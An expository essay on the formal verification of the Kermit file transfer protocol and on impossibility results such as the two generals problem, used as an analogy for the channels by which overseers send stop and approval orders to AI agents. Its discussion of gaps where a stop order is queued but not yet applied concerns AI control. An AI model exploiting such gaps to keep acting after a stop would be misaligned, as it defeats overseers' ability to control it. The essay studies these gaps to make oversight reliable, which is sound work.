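# Formal verification of the Kermit file transfer protocol as a model for verifying AI control channels

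## The Kermit protocol and the channel between an AI system and its overseers

Kermit is a protocol for copying files between computers over unreliable lines. A protocol is a set of rules that sets which messages two programs may exchange and how each must respond. Frank da Cruz and Bill Catchings designed Kermit at Columbia University in 1981. In 1995, James Huggins published a mathematical proof that it delivers files correctly.

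The people who oversee an AI agent send it instructions, such as "stop", and read the reports it sends back. The path that carries these messages is a control channel. It can fail in some of the ways a file transfer can, since a message may get lost or arrive damaged, late or twice. Huggins did not write the proof with AI in mind, and no published work appears to have applied it to AI since. The comparison between Kermit and a control channel is an analogy, but people can test its parts separately.

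### Why serial lines needed a protocol

*Kermit* (da Cruz and Catchings, 1983) explains that Columbia University's large shared computers could no longer hold every student's files, so students needed to carry their work away on floppy disks. They first had to move it from a shared computer to a desktop machine. The only connection all these computers had in common was the serial line, the cable or telephone circuit that normally joined a terminal (a keyboard and screen) to its computer. *Kermit Protocol 40th Anniversary* (da Cruz, 2021) dates the first transfer, between two copies of the same program joined by a cable, to 29 April 1981. A transfer between two different kinds of machine followed a few weeks later.

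Electrical noise on a serial line garbles characters or adds extra ones, a slow computer discards input it cannot take in fast enough, and a faulty connector can silence the line for a while. The computers also caused trouble because they treated all input as typing. ASCII, the standard code that numbers characters from 0 to 127, includes 33 control characters, which have no printed form and serve as signals to equipment. On Columbia's DECSYSTEM-20 mainframe, 17 of them triggered special functions in the command processor. The mainframe's communications hardware also allotted memory as if all input were typed by hand, and on some machines a burst of more than 60 to 100 characters was enough to lose data.

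The 95 printable characters got through on every machine da Cruz and Catchings had come across. So Kermit splits a file into packets of at most 96 characters, and every character in a packet except the first is printable.

### One packet, field by field

The sample below is from a transfer of a text about the moon's motion. Kermit writes a small number as a single printable character by adding 32 and taking the ASCII character with that code, so 6 becomes `&` (code 38).

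| Field | In the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Control-A | A packet starts here |
| Length | `E` | 37 more characters follow |
| Sequence number | `&` | This is packet 6 |
| Type | `D` | The packet carries file data |
| Data | ` of#M#Jconstructing a theory conta` | 34 characters of encoded text |
| Check | `5` | The check value is 21 |

A receiving program ignores everything on the line until the mark, so noise between packets does no harm. If a second mark arrives before the program has read the stated number of characters, the program drops the packet and starts again from the new mark. Sequence numbers run from 0 to 63, then return to 0. The type is one letter: `S` opens a transfer, `F` carries a file name, `D` carries data, `Z` ends a file and `B` ends the transmission. The receiver answers with `Y`, an acknowledgement that a packet arrived intact, or `N`, a negative acknowledgement,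 which requests the packet again. Either side can send `E` to report a fatal error.

Both sides compute the check, and the receiver accepts the packet only if its own result matches the one in the packet. The formula in da Cruz (1986), in *Kermit Protocol Manual*, is

$$\text{check} = \left(s + \frac{s \text{ AND } 192}{64}\right) \text{ AND } 63$$

where $s$ is the sum of the ASCII codes from the length field to the end of the data, and AND keeps the binary digits that two numbers have in common. For the sample, $s$ is 3,349. The fraction comes to zero, and what remains is the remainder of 3,349 on division by 64, which is 21.

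If all errors were equally likely, the six-bit check would miss about one damaged packet in 64, though da Cruz and Catchings point out that real errors are not equally likely and report that the short check worked well in practice. The two programs can agree on a longer check, which lowers the figure to one in 4,096. Whichever check they use, the claim that Kermit delivers files correctly depends on the assumption that the line never damages a packet in a way the check misses.

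### How the encoding keeps data apart from signals

A file can contain any byte, including Control-A, and an unencoded Control-A in the data would make the receiver start reading a new packet in the middle of the old one. Kermit's sender therefore replaces every control character in the data with `#` followed by the printable character whose code differs by 64. Control-A (code 1) becomes `#A` (code 65), and the carriage return and linefeed that end a line of text become `#M` and `#J`, as in the sample. The sender encodes a literal `#` as `##`. The receiver reverses these substitutions before writing the data to disk.

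On an undamaged line, Control-A occurs only at the start of a packet. The letter B inside a file cannot end the transmission, because the receiver reads the type only from a packet's fourth character. Even a file made up entirely of printed Kermit packets would go through as ordinary data. The encoding adds about 5% more characters for typical text and 26.6% for a file of random bytes. Language models have no encoding that reliably separates instructions from the material they work on, because both reach them in one stream of text.

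Noise can still turn another character into Control-A. The receiver then discards the real packet and starts reading a spurious one, which the check must detect.

### One transfer from start to finish

Da Cruz and Catchings print the log of a real transfer of a file named MOON.DOC. The sender starts with a Send-Init packet, number 0, which gives the longest packet it will accept, how many seconds the receiver should wait for it before acting, and which character marks encoded data. The receiver acknowledges with its own values for these settings. Packet 1 contains the file name, and packet 2 contains the first part of the text.

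A burst of noise inserts three percent signs into the middle of a word in packet 3. The check fails, so the receiver returns a negative acknowledgement for that packet. The sender retransmits it, the receiver acknowledges it, and the transfer moves on to packet 4. After the last of the text, the sender transmits an end-of-file packet and an end-of-transmission packet, and the receiver acknowledges both.

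In Kermit, the sender waits for a response to each packet before it sends the next. If no response arrives in time, it resends the current packet. Sometimes the packet arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost, so the receiver ends up with two copies. The receiver must acknowledge the second copy but discard it, because otherwise the file on disk would contain the same data twice.

Da Cruz limits repetition to around five tries in the manual, after which the program ends the transaction. A Kermit program that follows the manual will therefore fail to transfer the file if the line is bad enough.

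### An agent and its overseer

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database on a server. Its overseer is elsewhere and can send the messages "pause", "stop" and "approve". Steps such as deleting the old records need approval. The overseer receives status reports of "running", "waiting for approval" or "stopped". The AI model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into commands on the server. This software is the enforcement point, the component that can apply or refuse a control instruction. The endpoints are the programs, people and models at the two ends of the channel.

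The overseer would presumably want at least the following.

- After a stop takes effect, the agent takes no further action.
- Every stop that the overseer sends eventually takes effect.
- The agent deletes records only after the overseer has approved that deletion, and one approval never counts for two deletions.
- No report gets altered or lost on the way.

"Takes effect" is ambiguous, because sending a stop, delivering it and applying it are separate events. The AI company Anthropic runs a commercial service for agents with a channel much like the imagined one, with an interrupt message, allow and deny messages for individual actions, and a stream of status events. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the documentation as of November 2026, the call that sends an interrupt returns as soon as the service has queued it, and the session keeps running until the agent applies it.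 A model response in progress stops at once, but the interrupt can take longer to apply while the agent's tool calls (requests to other software, such as a command on a server) are still running. During that interval, an overseer who assumed the agent had stopped because the call had returned would be wrong. A later status event reports the stop, but it gives the same reason code as a turn that finished by itself.

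Kermit also has a stop signal, but delivering it reliably does not guarantee that the sender will act on it. To abandon a file, a receiver can put the letter `X` in the data field of an acknowledgement. The feature is optional, and da Cruz explains that a sender without it ignores the letter and continues sending. The stop can therefore fail even when every packet arrives undamaged with a matching check. The receiver can instead send an error packet, which should make any Kermit program halt.

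### Safety, liveness and invariants

To prove anything about such wishes, one has to state them as properties of every possible run of a system. Lamport's textbook *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) sets out the standard approach, in which a run is a sequence of states and a program is correct if every possible run has the desired properties. This is a stricter standard than working 99.99% of the time. Lamport uses it because the order of steps in interacting programs varies from run to run, testing covers only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and a small change elsewhere in the machine can make a program fail after years of working.

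A safety property states that something bad never happens. Examples are the condition on approvals and the requirement that no action occurs after a stop takes effect. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as every stop taking effect. The requirement for reports combines a safety property, that the overseer never accepts an altered report, with a liveness property, that every report eventually arrives.

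Safety properties alone are not enough, because a system can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, as the newsletter Computer Things notes. A Kermit receiver that rejected every packet would never store a wrong file, and a control channel that dropped every message would never deliver a forged approval. Liveness alone is also weak, because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a stop that takes effect a year later still satisfies it. "Every stop takes effect within ten seconds" is a safety property, because it is violated as soon as ten seconds pass without the stop taking effect.

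Proofs of safety usually rest on an invariant, a statement that is true in the starting state and that every step preserves, so it holds in every reachable state. Lamport illustrates the idea with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. From 12 and 16 it goes to 12 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4. Each subtraction leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, because any number that divides both numbers also divides their difference. So when the two numbers are equal, each is the greatest common divisor of the original pair. Proving that the method stops takes a separate argument. Each step makes the sum of the two numbers smaller, and a sum of positive whole numbers cannot shrink forever.

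A natural candidate for an invariant of Kermit is that what the receiver has written is a prefix of the sender's file. This holds at the start, when the receiver has written nothing. The rule that the receiver discards duplicate packets helps preserve it.

A possible invariant for the agent is "if the agent's status is stopped, no action is under way". Starting an action cannot break this invariant if the software does so only while the status is "running", but applying a stop during an action can. To prevent this, the software must either kill the action before changing the status or wait for it to end. Killing it may leave the records half moved, and waiting makes the liveness of "stop" depend on the action finishing.

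### Finite-state models

A finite-state model describes a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The table of basic Kermit operation in da Cruz's manual is close to such a model. It has ten states: five for sending, three for receiving, one for completion and one for an aborted transfer. In the state for sending file data, a negative acknowledgement leaves the program in that state, a good acknowledgement makes it fetch the next part of the file, and at the end of the file it moves to the state for sending the end-of-file packet. The table leaves out timeouts and the file's contents, and such omissions keep a model small enough to reason about.

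A model of the agent can be even smaller. Its status is running, paused or stopped, an action is either under way or not, and a stop message is either in transit or not. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, and in two of them the status is stopped while an action is under way. The safety question is whether any sequence of permitted steps leads from the starting state to either of those two, which a person can work out on paper.

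### The protocol, a model of it and a program

"Kermit" is the name of both a protocol and the many programs that implement it, as da Cruz explains in *About Kermit*. Its designers, da Cruz and Catchings, insisted on the difference, calling their creation "not a portable program, but a portable protocol". A formal proof is about a model, which is a simplified mathematical description of the protocol, and it applies to a program only to the extent that the program behaves as the model does. If a programmer forgets to discard duplicate packets, the program is faulty even though the proof is still true. The gap between protocol and program was plain in Kermit's case. The sixth edition of da Cruz's manual dropped the sample program printed in earlier editions because it "was not a particularly good example of how to write a Kermit program".

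A model also includes assumptions about its environment. Lamport remarks that Euclid's algorithm gives wrong answers if the operating system can change the two numbers at will, so anyone who claims correctness must state what the environment may do. Kermit's manual assumes that, apart from noise, the line passes all printable characters and one control character unchanged.

Huggins's proof covers only file transfer. The Kermit Project's *Kermit Protocol* page presents it alongside the computer scientist Donald Knuth's 1987 hope that readers would find ways to prove versions of Kermit correct "in the mathematical sense". Both ends of a Kermit transfer are programs with short, fixed rules, but one end of a control channel may be a language model, whose behavior nobody has described in a table of ten states.

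Each part of the analogy therefore has to be justified separately. Engineers can measure whether a given control channel loses, repeats or reorders messages in the ways a formal model allows for. They can use formal proof to check whether the software around the AI model follows the protocol's rules. They need experiments to find out what the AI model does with an instruction that reaches it intact, though this matters less where the enforcement point can stop the agent without the model's cooperation.

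## The 1995 written proof that Kermit delivers files correctly

In the foreword to da Cruz's 1987 book on Kermit, Donald Knuth complained that people wrongly leave input and output outside "real" computer science, and wrote that computer scientists have a duty to handle the constraints of real machines cleanly. This complaint led him to hope for a proof of Kermit based on "high-level concepts and invariant relations".

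James Huggins, at the University of Michigan, took up the challenge. On 21 July 1995, he told a newsgroup for Kermit users that he had finished such a proof, and summarised its two results (Huggins, 1995, *Kermit Proof of Correctness Available*). Kermit is safe, meaning that anyone who receives a file can be sure it is the file the sender sent. It is also live, meaning that a file reaches the other end if "the network isn't too bad", a condition that applies only to this second result.

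The paper is 40 pages long and appeared in a book edited by the computer scientist Egon Börger. In the annotated bibliography *Abstract State Machines 1988-1998*, Börger and Huggins (2018) record that the paper specifies and verifies Kermit at several layers of abstraction, including sliding windows, an extension that lets the sender transmit several packets before receiving the first acknowledgement. They describe its scope a little differently elsewhere. Huggins, in an announcement, refers to the "core" protocol, while Börger, in *Alternating Bit and Sliding Window File Transfer Protocol*, calls it the full protocol. Neither description mentions Kermit's other extensions, such as long packets, so it is safest to read the proof as covering basic transfer and sliding windows.

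### Abstract state machines

Huggins wrote the proof in evolving algebras, a notation that Yuri Gurevich introduced in 1988 and that is now called abstract state machines. Dini, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Tutorial on the Executable ASM Specification of the AB Protocol*, describe these as generalised finite-state machines. The state of an abstract state machine can contain any mathematical object, including a file of any length or a counter with no upper limit. The ten-state table in Kermit's manual leaves out the contents of the file, which a proof that the right file arrives has to include.

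The program of such a machine is a finite set of rules of the form "if *condition* then *updates*". The condition, or guard, is a statement that is true or false in the current state. An update gives a new value to one location, such as a variable or an entry in a table. At each step the machine finds every rule whose guard is true, computes all the new values from the old state, and makes all the changes at once. The updates $x := y$ and $y := x$ therefore swap the values of $x$ and $y$, whereas an ordinary program that ran them in order would leave both variables with the original value of $y$. If two updates give different values to the same location, they are inconsistent and do not produce a next state.

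Anything not named in an update stays the same. This makes invariants easier to prove, because a rule cannot break an invariant if it changes nothing the invariant depends on.

The layers of abstraction come from a method that Dini and colleagues call iterative refinement. The modeller starts with a simple model that follows the requirements closely, then adds detail in stages. A refinement proof shows that each step of the more detailed model matches a permitted step of the simpler one, so the modeller does not have to prove everything again. With suitable tools, the models can also run on a computer, so people who know the real system can try a model and object if it behaves wrongly.

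### Börger's model of the alternating-bit protocol

Kermit recovers from lost packets using an older method, the alternating-bit protocol, which Dini and colleagues describe as the core of Kermit. Bartlett and colleagues published the protocol in 1969 as an improvement on a design from the year before. The sender attaches one bit to each item, alternating between 1 and 0 from one item to the next.

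Börger gives a compact abstract state machine for this protocol and notes that Huggins's paper uses variations of it. In Börger's model, a sender has items $F(1), \dots, F(n)$, and a receiver stores what it accepts as $G(1), G(2)$ and so on. Börger calls the items files, but in Kermit each would be the contents of one packet. The line can lose messages, but it delivers the rest unchanged and in order.

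The sender keeps a round number $s$, and the receiver keeps its own, $r$. At the start, $s = 0$, $r = 1$ and no messages are on the line. The bit is 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds.

The sender has three rules:

- When it is ready to send and $s < n$, it sends $F(s+1)$ with the bit for round $s+1$, adds one to $s$, and begins to wait.
- When it is waiting and its timer runs out, it sends $F(s)$ again with the same bit.
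- When it is waiting and an acknowledgement arrives with the bit for round $s$, it stops resending and becomes ready for the next item. It discards an acknowledgement with the other bit.

In the first rule, sending the item and increasing $s$ happen in one step, so the $s+1$ in the message is computed from the old value of $s$.

The receiver's rules are:

- When an item arrives with the bit for round $r$, it stores the item as $G(r)$, sends the bit back as an acknowledgement, and adds one to $r$.
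- When an item arrives with the other bit, it does not store it.
- When its timer runs out, it repeats its previous acknowledgement. The timer can start at infinity, so that this never happens before the first item has arrived.

Kermit uses packet numbers from 0 to 63 where Börger's model uses a bit, but the table for receiving data in da Cruz's manual works in much the same way. If the receiver is waiting for data packet $n$ and packet $n$ arrives, the receiver stores and acknowledges it. If packet $n-1$ arrives, the receiver acknowledges it again without storing it. If a data packet with any other number arrives, the receiver sends an error and aborts. So at any point basic Kermit accepts only two neighbouring numbers, which a single bit could tell apart.

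### A transfer with a lost acknowledgement

Suppose the sender has two items, A and B, and the line loses the first acknowledgement.

| Step | Event | $s$ | $r$ | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sender sends A with bit 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 2 | The receiver stores A and acknowledges with bit 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | The line loses the acknowledgement | 1 | 2 | A |
| 4 | The sender's timer runs out, and it sends A with bit 1 again | 1 | 2 | A |
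| 5 | The receiver, now waiting for bit 0, does not store the second copy | 1 | 2 | A |
| 6 | The receiver repeats the acknowledgement with bit 1, which arrives and ends round 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 7 | The sender sends B with bit 0 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 8 | The receiver stores B and acknowledges with bit 0 | 2 | 3 | A, B |

Without the bit, the receiver could not interpret the message in step 5. Comparing contents would not help, because a file can contain the same line twice in a row, and then a second A would be the correct next item.

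An overseer's "approve" message raises the same problem. If the overseer's software resends an approval because the acknowledgement got lost, the enforcement point has to determine whether it has received one approval twice or two approvals. Numbering the approvals distinguishes these cases, so that one approval can't count for two deletions.

A Kermit sender waiting for an acknowledgement of packet $n$ may instead receive a negative acknowledgement for packet $n+1$. The sender can treat this as an acknowledgement of $n$, because the receiver requests $n+1$ only after it has stored $n$.

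### The invariant and the induction over rounds

Börger remarks that correctness is easy to prove by induction on rounds. The proof shows that the first round is correct, and that if one round is correct, so is the next. The details take some care, because the invariant has to describe the messages on the line as well as the two programs. An old copy of a message that is still in transit could cause harm. The following invariant is enough.

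- The receiver has stored the right items so far: $G(i) = F(i)$ for every $i < r$. Also, $r$ is either $s$ or $s+1$.
- If $r = s$, the items on the line are copies of $F(s-1)$ followed by copies of $F(s)$, and all acknowledgements on the line are for round $s-1$.
- If $r = s+1$, the items on the line are all copies of $F(s)$, and the acknowledgements are for round $s-1$ followed by ones for round $s$.

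Any of these groups of messages may be empty. At the start they are all empty and $r = s + 1$, so the invariant holds.

When $r = s$, the sender is waiting and the receiver does not yet have $F(s)$. Any leftover copy of $F(s-1)$ has the wrong bit, so the receiver does not store it. The acknowledgements on the line also have the wrong bit, so the sender keeps waiting. Neither round number can change until a copy of $F(s)$ arrives. The receiver then stores it as $G(s)$, which is the right place, and moves on to round $s+1$. Since the line preserves order, no copies of $F(s-1)$ can still be behind this copy of $F(s)$, and the invariant's description of the case $r = s+1$ now holds.

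In that case, further copies of $F(s)$ have the wrong bit, so the receiver does not store $F(s)$ twice. The sender discards acknowledgements for round $s-1$ and ends the round when the first acknowledgement for round $s$ arrives. By then the line holds no acknowledgements for round $s-1$. When the sender starts the next round, it puts the new item in the line behind any leftover copies of $F(s)$, which gives the case $r = s$ again with $s$ one higher.

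One bit is enough because the messages travelling in either direction come from at most two neighbouring rounds. The argument places no limit on how many messages the line loses.

Liveness requires a limit on message loss, so Börger assumes that the line never loses infinitely many messages in a row. The sender resends $F(s)$ until it gets an acknowledgement, so a copy must eventually arrive. The receiver then repeats its acknowledgement until one arrives, which ends the round. After $n$ rounds, the receiver has everything and the sender has an acknowledgement for all of it. Börger does not require the receiver to confirm that its last acknowledgement arrived.

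The argument relied twice on messages arriving in the order they were sent, and the protocol fails if they don't. If the line delays a spare copy of $F(1)$ until the receiver is waiting for $F(3)$, the receiver will store the first item as the third, because both messages have bit 1.

### Sliding windows

Waiting for each acknowledgement is slow when messages take a long time to arrive. Da Cruz's manual gives an example with packets of 900 bits and a delay of one second each way. At 300 bits per second, a packet takes three seconds to send and the sender then waits two seconds, so the overall rate is 180 bits per second. A line eight times as fast raises this only to about 379. The rate cannot exceed 450 on any line, because the sender still waits two seconds for every 900 bits.

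Leslie Spira's group at The Source Telecomputing designed an extension for Kermit that lets the sender have several unacknowledged packets at once, up to a limit called the window size. The receiver keeps a table of recent packets, so it can accept later ones while it waits for a missing one and still write the file in order.

Börger refines the alternating-bit model into a model of sliding windows. The refinement replaces the sender's single round number with two numbers, $low$ for the oldest unacknowledged item and $high$ for the newest item sent. The sender can send another item as long as the window from $low$ to $high$ is not full. When its timer runs out, it resends only item $low$. If an acknowledgement for a later item arrives first, the sender records it but does not change $low$ until the acknowledgement for item $low$ arrives.

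The receiver's window follows the sender's. When an item with a new highest index $i$ arrives, the receiver moves the top of its window to $i$ and can stop tracking every item up to $i - w$, where $w$ is the window size. This is safe because the sender could not have sent item $i$ before receiving acknowledgements for all of those items.

Kermit's receiver uses the same reasoning to decide when to write to disk. When a new packet arrives and the table is full, the receiver writes out its oldest packet, whose acknowledgement the sender must have received by then. If the receiver never got a good copy of that packet, it aborts the transfer, so the program in effect checks part of the invariant while it runs.

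Börger's slides also contain a small example of refinement. In the first version of the sliding-window model, the receiver stores an item again each time another copy arrives. In the refined version, it stores an item only if its place is still empty. All copies of an item are the same, so both versions produce the same stored file.

In this model each message carries its full index, which can grow without limit. Copies of different items therefore always have different indexes, and Börger no longer needs to assume that messages arrive in order. Kermit, however, has only 64 packet numbers and has to reuse them.

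### How large the window can be

Reusing packet numbers limits the window size. The smallest clear example uses four numbers, 0 to 3, so the fifth packet is numbered 0 again. In the table below, the line delivers every packet but loses every acknowledgement.

| | Window of 3 | Window of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender sends packets numbered | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Receiver stores them and is ready for | 3, 0, 1 | 2, 3 |
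| Acknowledgements that arrive | none | none |
| Sender's timer runs out, and it resends | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver treats this packet as | the fifth packet | a repeat of the first |

With a window of 3, the receiver writes the first packet's contents where the fifth's belong, so the file is wrong even though the line damaged nothing and every check value matched. With a window of 2, number 0 is outside the receiver's window, so the receiver identifies the packet as a repeat and acknowledges it again.

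The general rule follows from which packets can arrive at a given moment. Let the packets be numbered without reusing numbers, and let $r$ be the first packet the receiver still lacks. Suppose a copy of packet $i$ arrives.

When the sender sent this copy, packet $i$ was in its window, so it had sent nothing beyond packet $i + w - 1$. The line preserves order, so the receiver cannot have anything beyond that packet either, and $r$ is at most $i + w$. On the other side, the sender could send packet $i$ only after it had acknowledgements for everything up to packet $i - w$. The receiver must already have had those packets, so $r$ is at least $i - w + 1$. Together these give

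$$r - w \le i \le r + w - 1.$$

This range contains $2w$ packets. The first $w$ are repeats and the other $w$ are new. With $N$ packet numbers, the receiver can always tell repeats from new packets only if the window size $w$ is at most $N/2$. The alternating-bit protocol is the smallest case, with two numbers and a window of one.

For Kermit's 64 packet numbers, the window limit is 32. The manual sets the maximum at 31 and suggests 8 as the standard size. According to the manual, the window is limited to half the range because the receiver must be able to recognise a new packet that arrives after a gap. A window of 31 uses 62 numbers at a time, and the receiver ignores a data packet that carries either of the remaining two.

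Proving a complete sliding-window protocol correct was much harder than this calculation suggests. In *Verifying a Sliding Window Protocol in μCRL*, Fokkink, Groote and colleagues (2003) proved one correct for every finite window size $n$ with $2n$ sequence numbers, and report that the work took 13 years. They showed that, seen from outside, the protocol behaves exactly like a queue with room for $2n$ messages. An important step was to prove the protocol correct with unlimited sequence numbers first and deal with their reuse separately. Many earlier proofs covered only unlimited sequence numbers, as Börger's model does, or only one fixed window size.

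### Damage that the check misses

In Börger's model, the line loses messages but never changes them. Real lines do change them, but the model still fits if the receiver detects and discards every damaged packet, because a discarded packet has the same effect as a lost one. Dini and colleagues list perfect error detection as an assumption for both the alternating-bit protocol and its predecessor.

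Kermit's standard six-bit check does not satisfy this condition, because it can miss damaged packets. When damage scrambles a packet thoroughly, all $2^6 = 64$ check values are equally likely and only one matches, so the check has a one in 64 chance of missing the damage. The chance that it catches all of $k$ such packets is $(63/64)^k$, which falls below one half at 45 packets.

| Check | Chance that one damaged packet passes | Chance that at least one of 100 passes |
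|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1 in 64 | 79% |
| 12 bits | 1 in 4,096 | 2.4% |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 0.15% |

These figures apply to packets that are already damaged. If noise damages one packet in 1,000, da Cruz calculates in his book that a receiver using the short check accepts a damaged packet about once in 64,000 packets. About 1.6% of 1,000-packet files would then contain an error.

Random scrambling is a rough model of noise, and the six-bit check does better on some errors and worse on others. It catches any single flipped bit in the data but never a swap of two characters, because it depends only on the characters' sum. Da Cruz considers it weakest for binary files. The 16-bit check is a cyclic redundancy check, which treats the packet as one long binary number and keeps the remainder of a division. It catches every error of one or two bits, every burst shorter than 16 bits, and more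 than 99.99% of longer bursts.

Huggins's safety result is therefore best read as saying that the file is correct if no damaged packet passes the check. This condition also covers responses, because a sender that mistook a damaged packet for an acknowledgement would move on too early. The theorem is still useful because it reduces the question of whether a file is correct to the probability of an undetected error, which engineers can estimate and can lower by adding a few bits to the check. A modern control channel would presumably use a far longer check, so the assumption that accidental damage is detected would be the least worrying one there.

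### A network that "isn't too bad"

Huggins's announcement does not define "too bad". Börger's model allows any finite number of losses in a row. An actual Kermit program gives up after around five tries at one packet, so the condition has to be much stricter for a program.

A rough calculation shows how much stricter this condition is. If each try fails independently with probability $p$, and the program aborts after five failures on the same packet, the chance of an abort at a given packet is $p^5$. If one try in ten fails, this is 1 in 100,000, and a file of 1,000 packets fails to arrive about 1% of the time. If three tries in ten fail, the same file fails about 91% of the time. Real noise also comes in bursts, so one failure makes the next more likely, and a line that goes dead for a minute can end a transfer even if it works for the rest of the day.

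The retry limit affects only liveness. A program that gives up reports an error and leaves the transfer incomplete, but what it has stored so far is still a correct beginning of the file. This is less reassuring for a "stop" message, because the agent keeps running if the message never arrives. An overseer would want to know what happens after the last retry, which neither the model nor the theorem covers.

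### Ends that follow the rules

The proof also depends on both programs following their rules. It fails if a sender uses one number for two different packets, or if a receiver acknowledges an item it has not stored, so it does not cover faulty programs or dishonest participants. Kermit's check does not protect against dishonest participants either, since anyone can compute a matching value for a forged packet.

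Even when both programs follow the protocol, the acknowledgement of the last data packet doesn't prove that the file was saved. With sliding windows, Kermit's receiver acknowledges a data packet when it enters the packet in its table, which may be well before the packet reaches the disk, so a full disk could still spoil the transfer. The acknowledgement of the end-of-file packet is stronger evidence, because the receiver sends it only after it has written the whole table and closed the file.

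If a language model itself produced the acknowledgements on a control channel, very little would justify the assumption that both ends follow the rules.

### Written and machine-assisted proofs

A written proof can cover infinitely many cases. The induction over rounds holds for a file of any length and for every pattern of losses. A computer that visits all the reachable states of a model can do so only for the sizes someone has chosen. A written proof can also explain why a design works. The argument about windows, for example, shows without a test that a window of 33 packets would be too large for Kermit.

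People have to check the reasoning in a written proof, and they overlook things. Fokkink and colleagues found a deadlock, a state in which neither side can proceed, in a sliding-window protocol from a textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum. It could occur only after at least $n$ messages, which helps explain why readers missed it. Later editions of the textbook corrected it. The researchers then found another error in their own specification when they had a computer explore its states. They wrote their final proof by hand and checked its lemmas and invariants with PVS, a program that verifies each logical step.

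Computer-assisted proofs of this kind existed 14 years before Huggins's paper. In *A Mechanical Verification of the Alternating Bit Protocol*, DiVito (1981) wrote the sender and receiver as programs totalling fewer than 50 lines. He proved the safety property that the messages the receiver passes on always match the start of the sequence the sender took in, and are at most one message behind. DiVito did not prove liveness, and could leave the timer's behaviour unspecified because resending too early or too late never causes the receiver to accept a wrong message.

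The software turned the programs and their invariants into 17 logical statements to prove. Proving them took 28 lemmas in one verification system, Gypsy, and 19 in another, Affirm. DiVito needed the second system because Gypsy's prover did not directly support proofs by induction. He had to assume one lemma, that every bit is either zero or one. DiVito observed that many facts dismissed as "obvious" in a hand proof need long proofs when every detail has to be spelled out. Börger remarked that the same protocol is easy to prove correct, which suggests how much a written proof leaves the reader to fill in.

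Researchers have also used machine assistance to verify other protocols. Thompson, Sunshine and colleagues (1981) used Affirm in *Specification and Verification of Communication Protocols in AFFIRM Using State Transition Models*, and DiVito (1982), in *Verification of the Stenning Protocol*, verified another data transfer protocol with the Boyer-Moore theorem prover. Researchers have also used machines to check existing hand proofs about abstract state machines. Börger and Huggins list one case, in which Schellhorn and Ahrendt used the KIV verification system to check an earlier proof about compiling the programming language Prolog.

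Even with machine assistance, DiVito translated definitions from Gypsy to Affirm by hand, and a mistake there could have led to a proof of the wrong statement. Like Börger's model, DiVito's assumes that the line may lose messages but delivers the rest unchanged and in their original order. Neither model covers a damaged packet that passes Kermit's six-bit check, and checking the logic of the proofs would not reveal this omission.

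## Theorems on what no message channel can guarantee

Huggins and Börger each proved that a particular design delivers files over a line that loses messages. Computer scientists have also proved that no design can meet certain other requirements, including some that an overseer might well ask of a control channel.

### The two generals

The best-known of these theorems concerns two generals. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells their story. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross but may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

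General A sends a messenger to general B with the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A could confirm the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether the confirmation arrived.

To prove that no set of rules solves the problem, suppose that one does. Among all the runs in which the generals attack, take one with the fewest messages delivered before the attack. At least one message is delivered in this run, because B could not have heard of the plan without one. Now change the run so that the enemy captures the messenger carrying the last delivered message, and every later messenger. The sender of that message sees the same events as before and therefore still attacks. The rules guarantee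 that nobody attacks alone, so the other general attacks too. But this attack has one fewer delivered message than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

The proof holds even for a night when every messenger gets through, because the generals could not have ruled out a capture. They can still make failure very unlikely. If A decides to attack regardless and sends ten messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, B misses the plan on average once in ten billion nights.

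Kermit does not contradict the theorem, because a file transfer does not require both ends to act together. The receiver can store the file without knowing whether its last acknowledgement arrived.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses define "know" so that it applies to programs as well as people. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible run that matches what the program has observed so far. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

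These levels can matter in practice, as an old puzzle about muddy children shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that he or she is muddy, and they always answer at the same time. If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, both answer "no" once and then "yes". Without the announcement, they answer "no" forever. Both could already see that at least one of them was muddy, but Alice did not know that Bob knew this, since her own forehead might have been clean. Telling each child privately would not have changed that.

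Halpern and Moses proved that whenever two generals follow a correct plan and attack, the attack is common knowledge between them, which requires every level of mutual knowledge at once. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages is enough. *Common knowledge revisited* restates their general result that, where delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

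Halpern explains in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that even on a line that never loses a message, delivery can never become common knowledge if there is no limit on how long it may take. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems cannot attain common knowledge, because it requires actions at exactly the same moment. Weaker goals are often attainable, such as having two endpoints act within a fixed time of each other.

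### A stop order and its acknowledgements

The same levels appear when an overseer sends a stop order to an agent's enforcement point.

| Latest message delivered | What its delivery establishes |
|---|---|
| Stop order | The enforcement point knows of the order |
| Acknowledgement | The overseer knows that the enforcement point knows |
| Confirmation of the acknowledgement | The enforcement point knows that the overseer knows this |
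| Reply to the confirmation | The overseer knows that the confirmation arrived |

The overseer can be certain that the order arrived once the acknowledgement comes back. The overseer has to send a third message to let the agent's side know that the acknowledgement arrived, and needs a fourth to learn whether the third did. No protocol can guarantee in advance that any of these messages will get through, and no exchange can make both sides certain that the order arrived, that the other side knows this, that the other side knows they know it, and so on without end.

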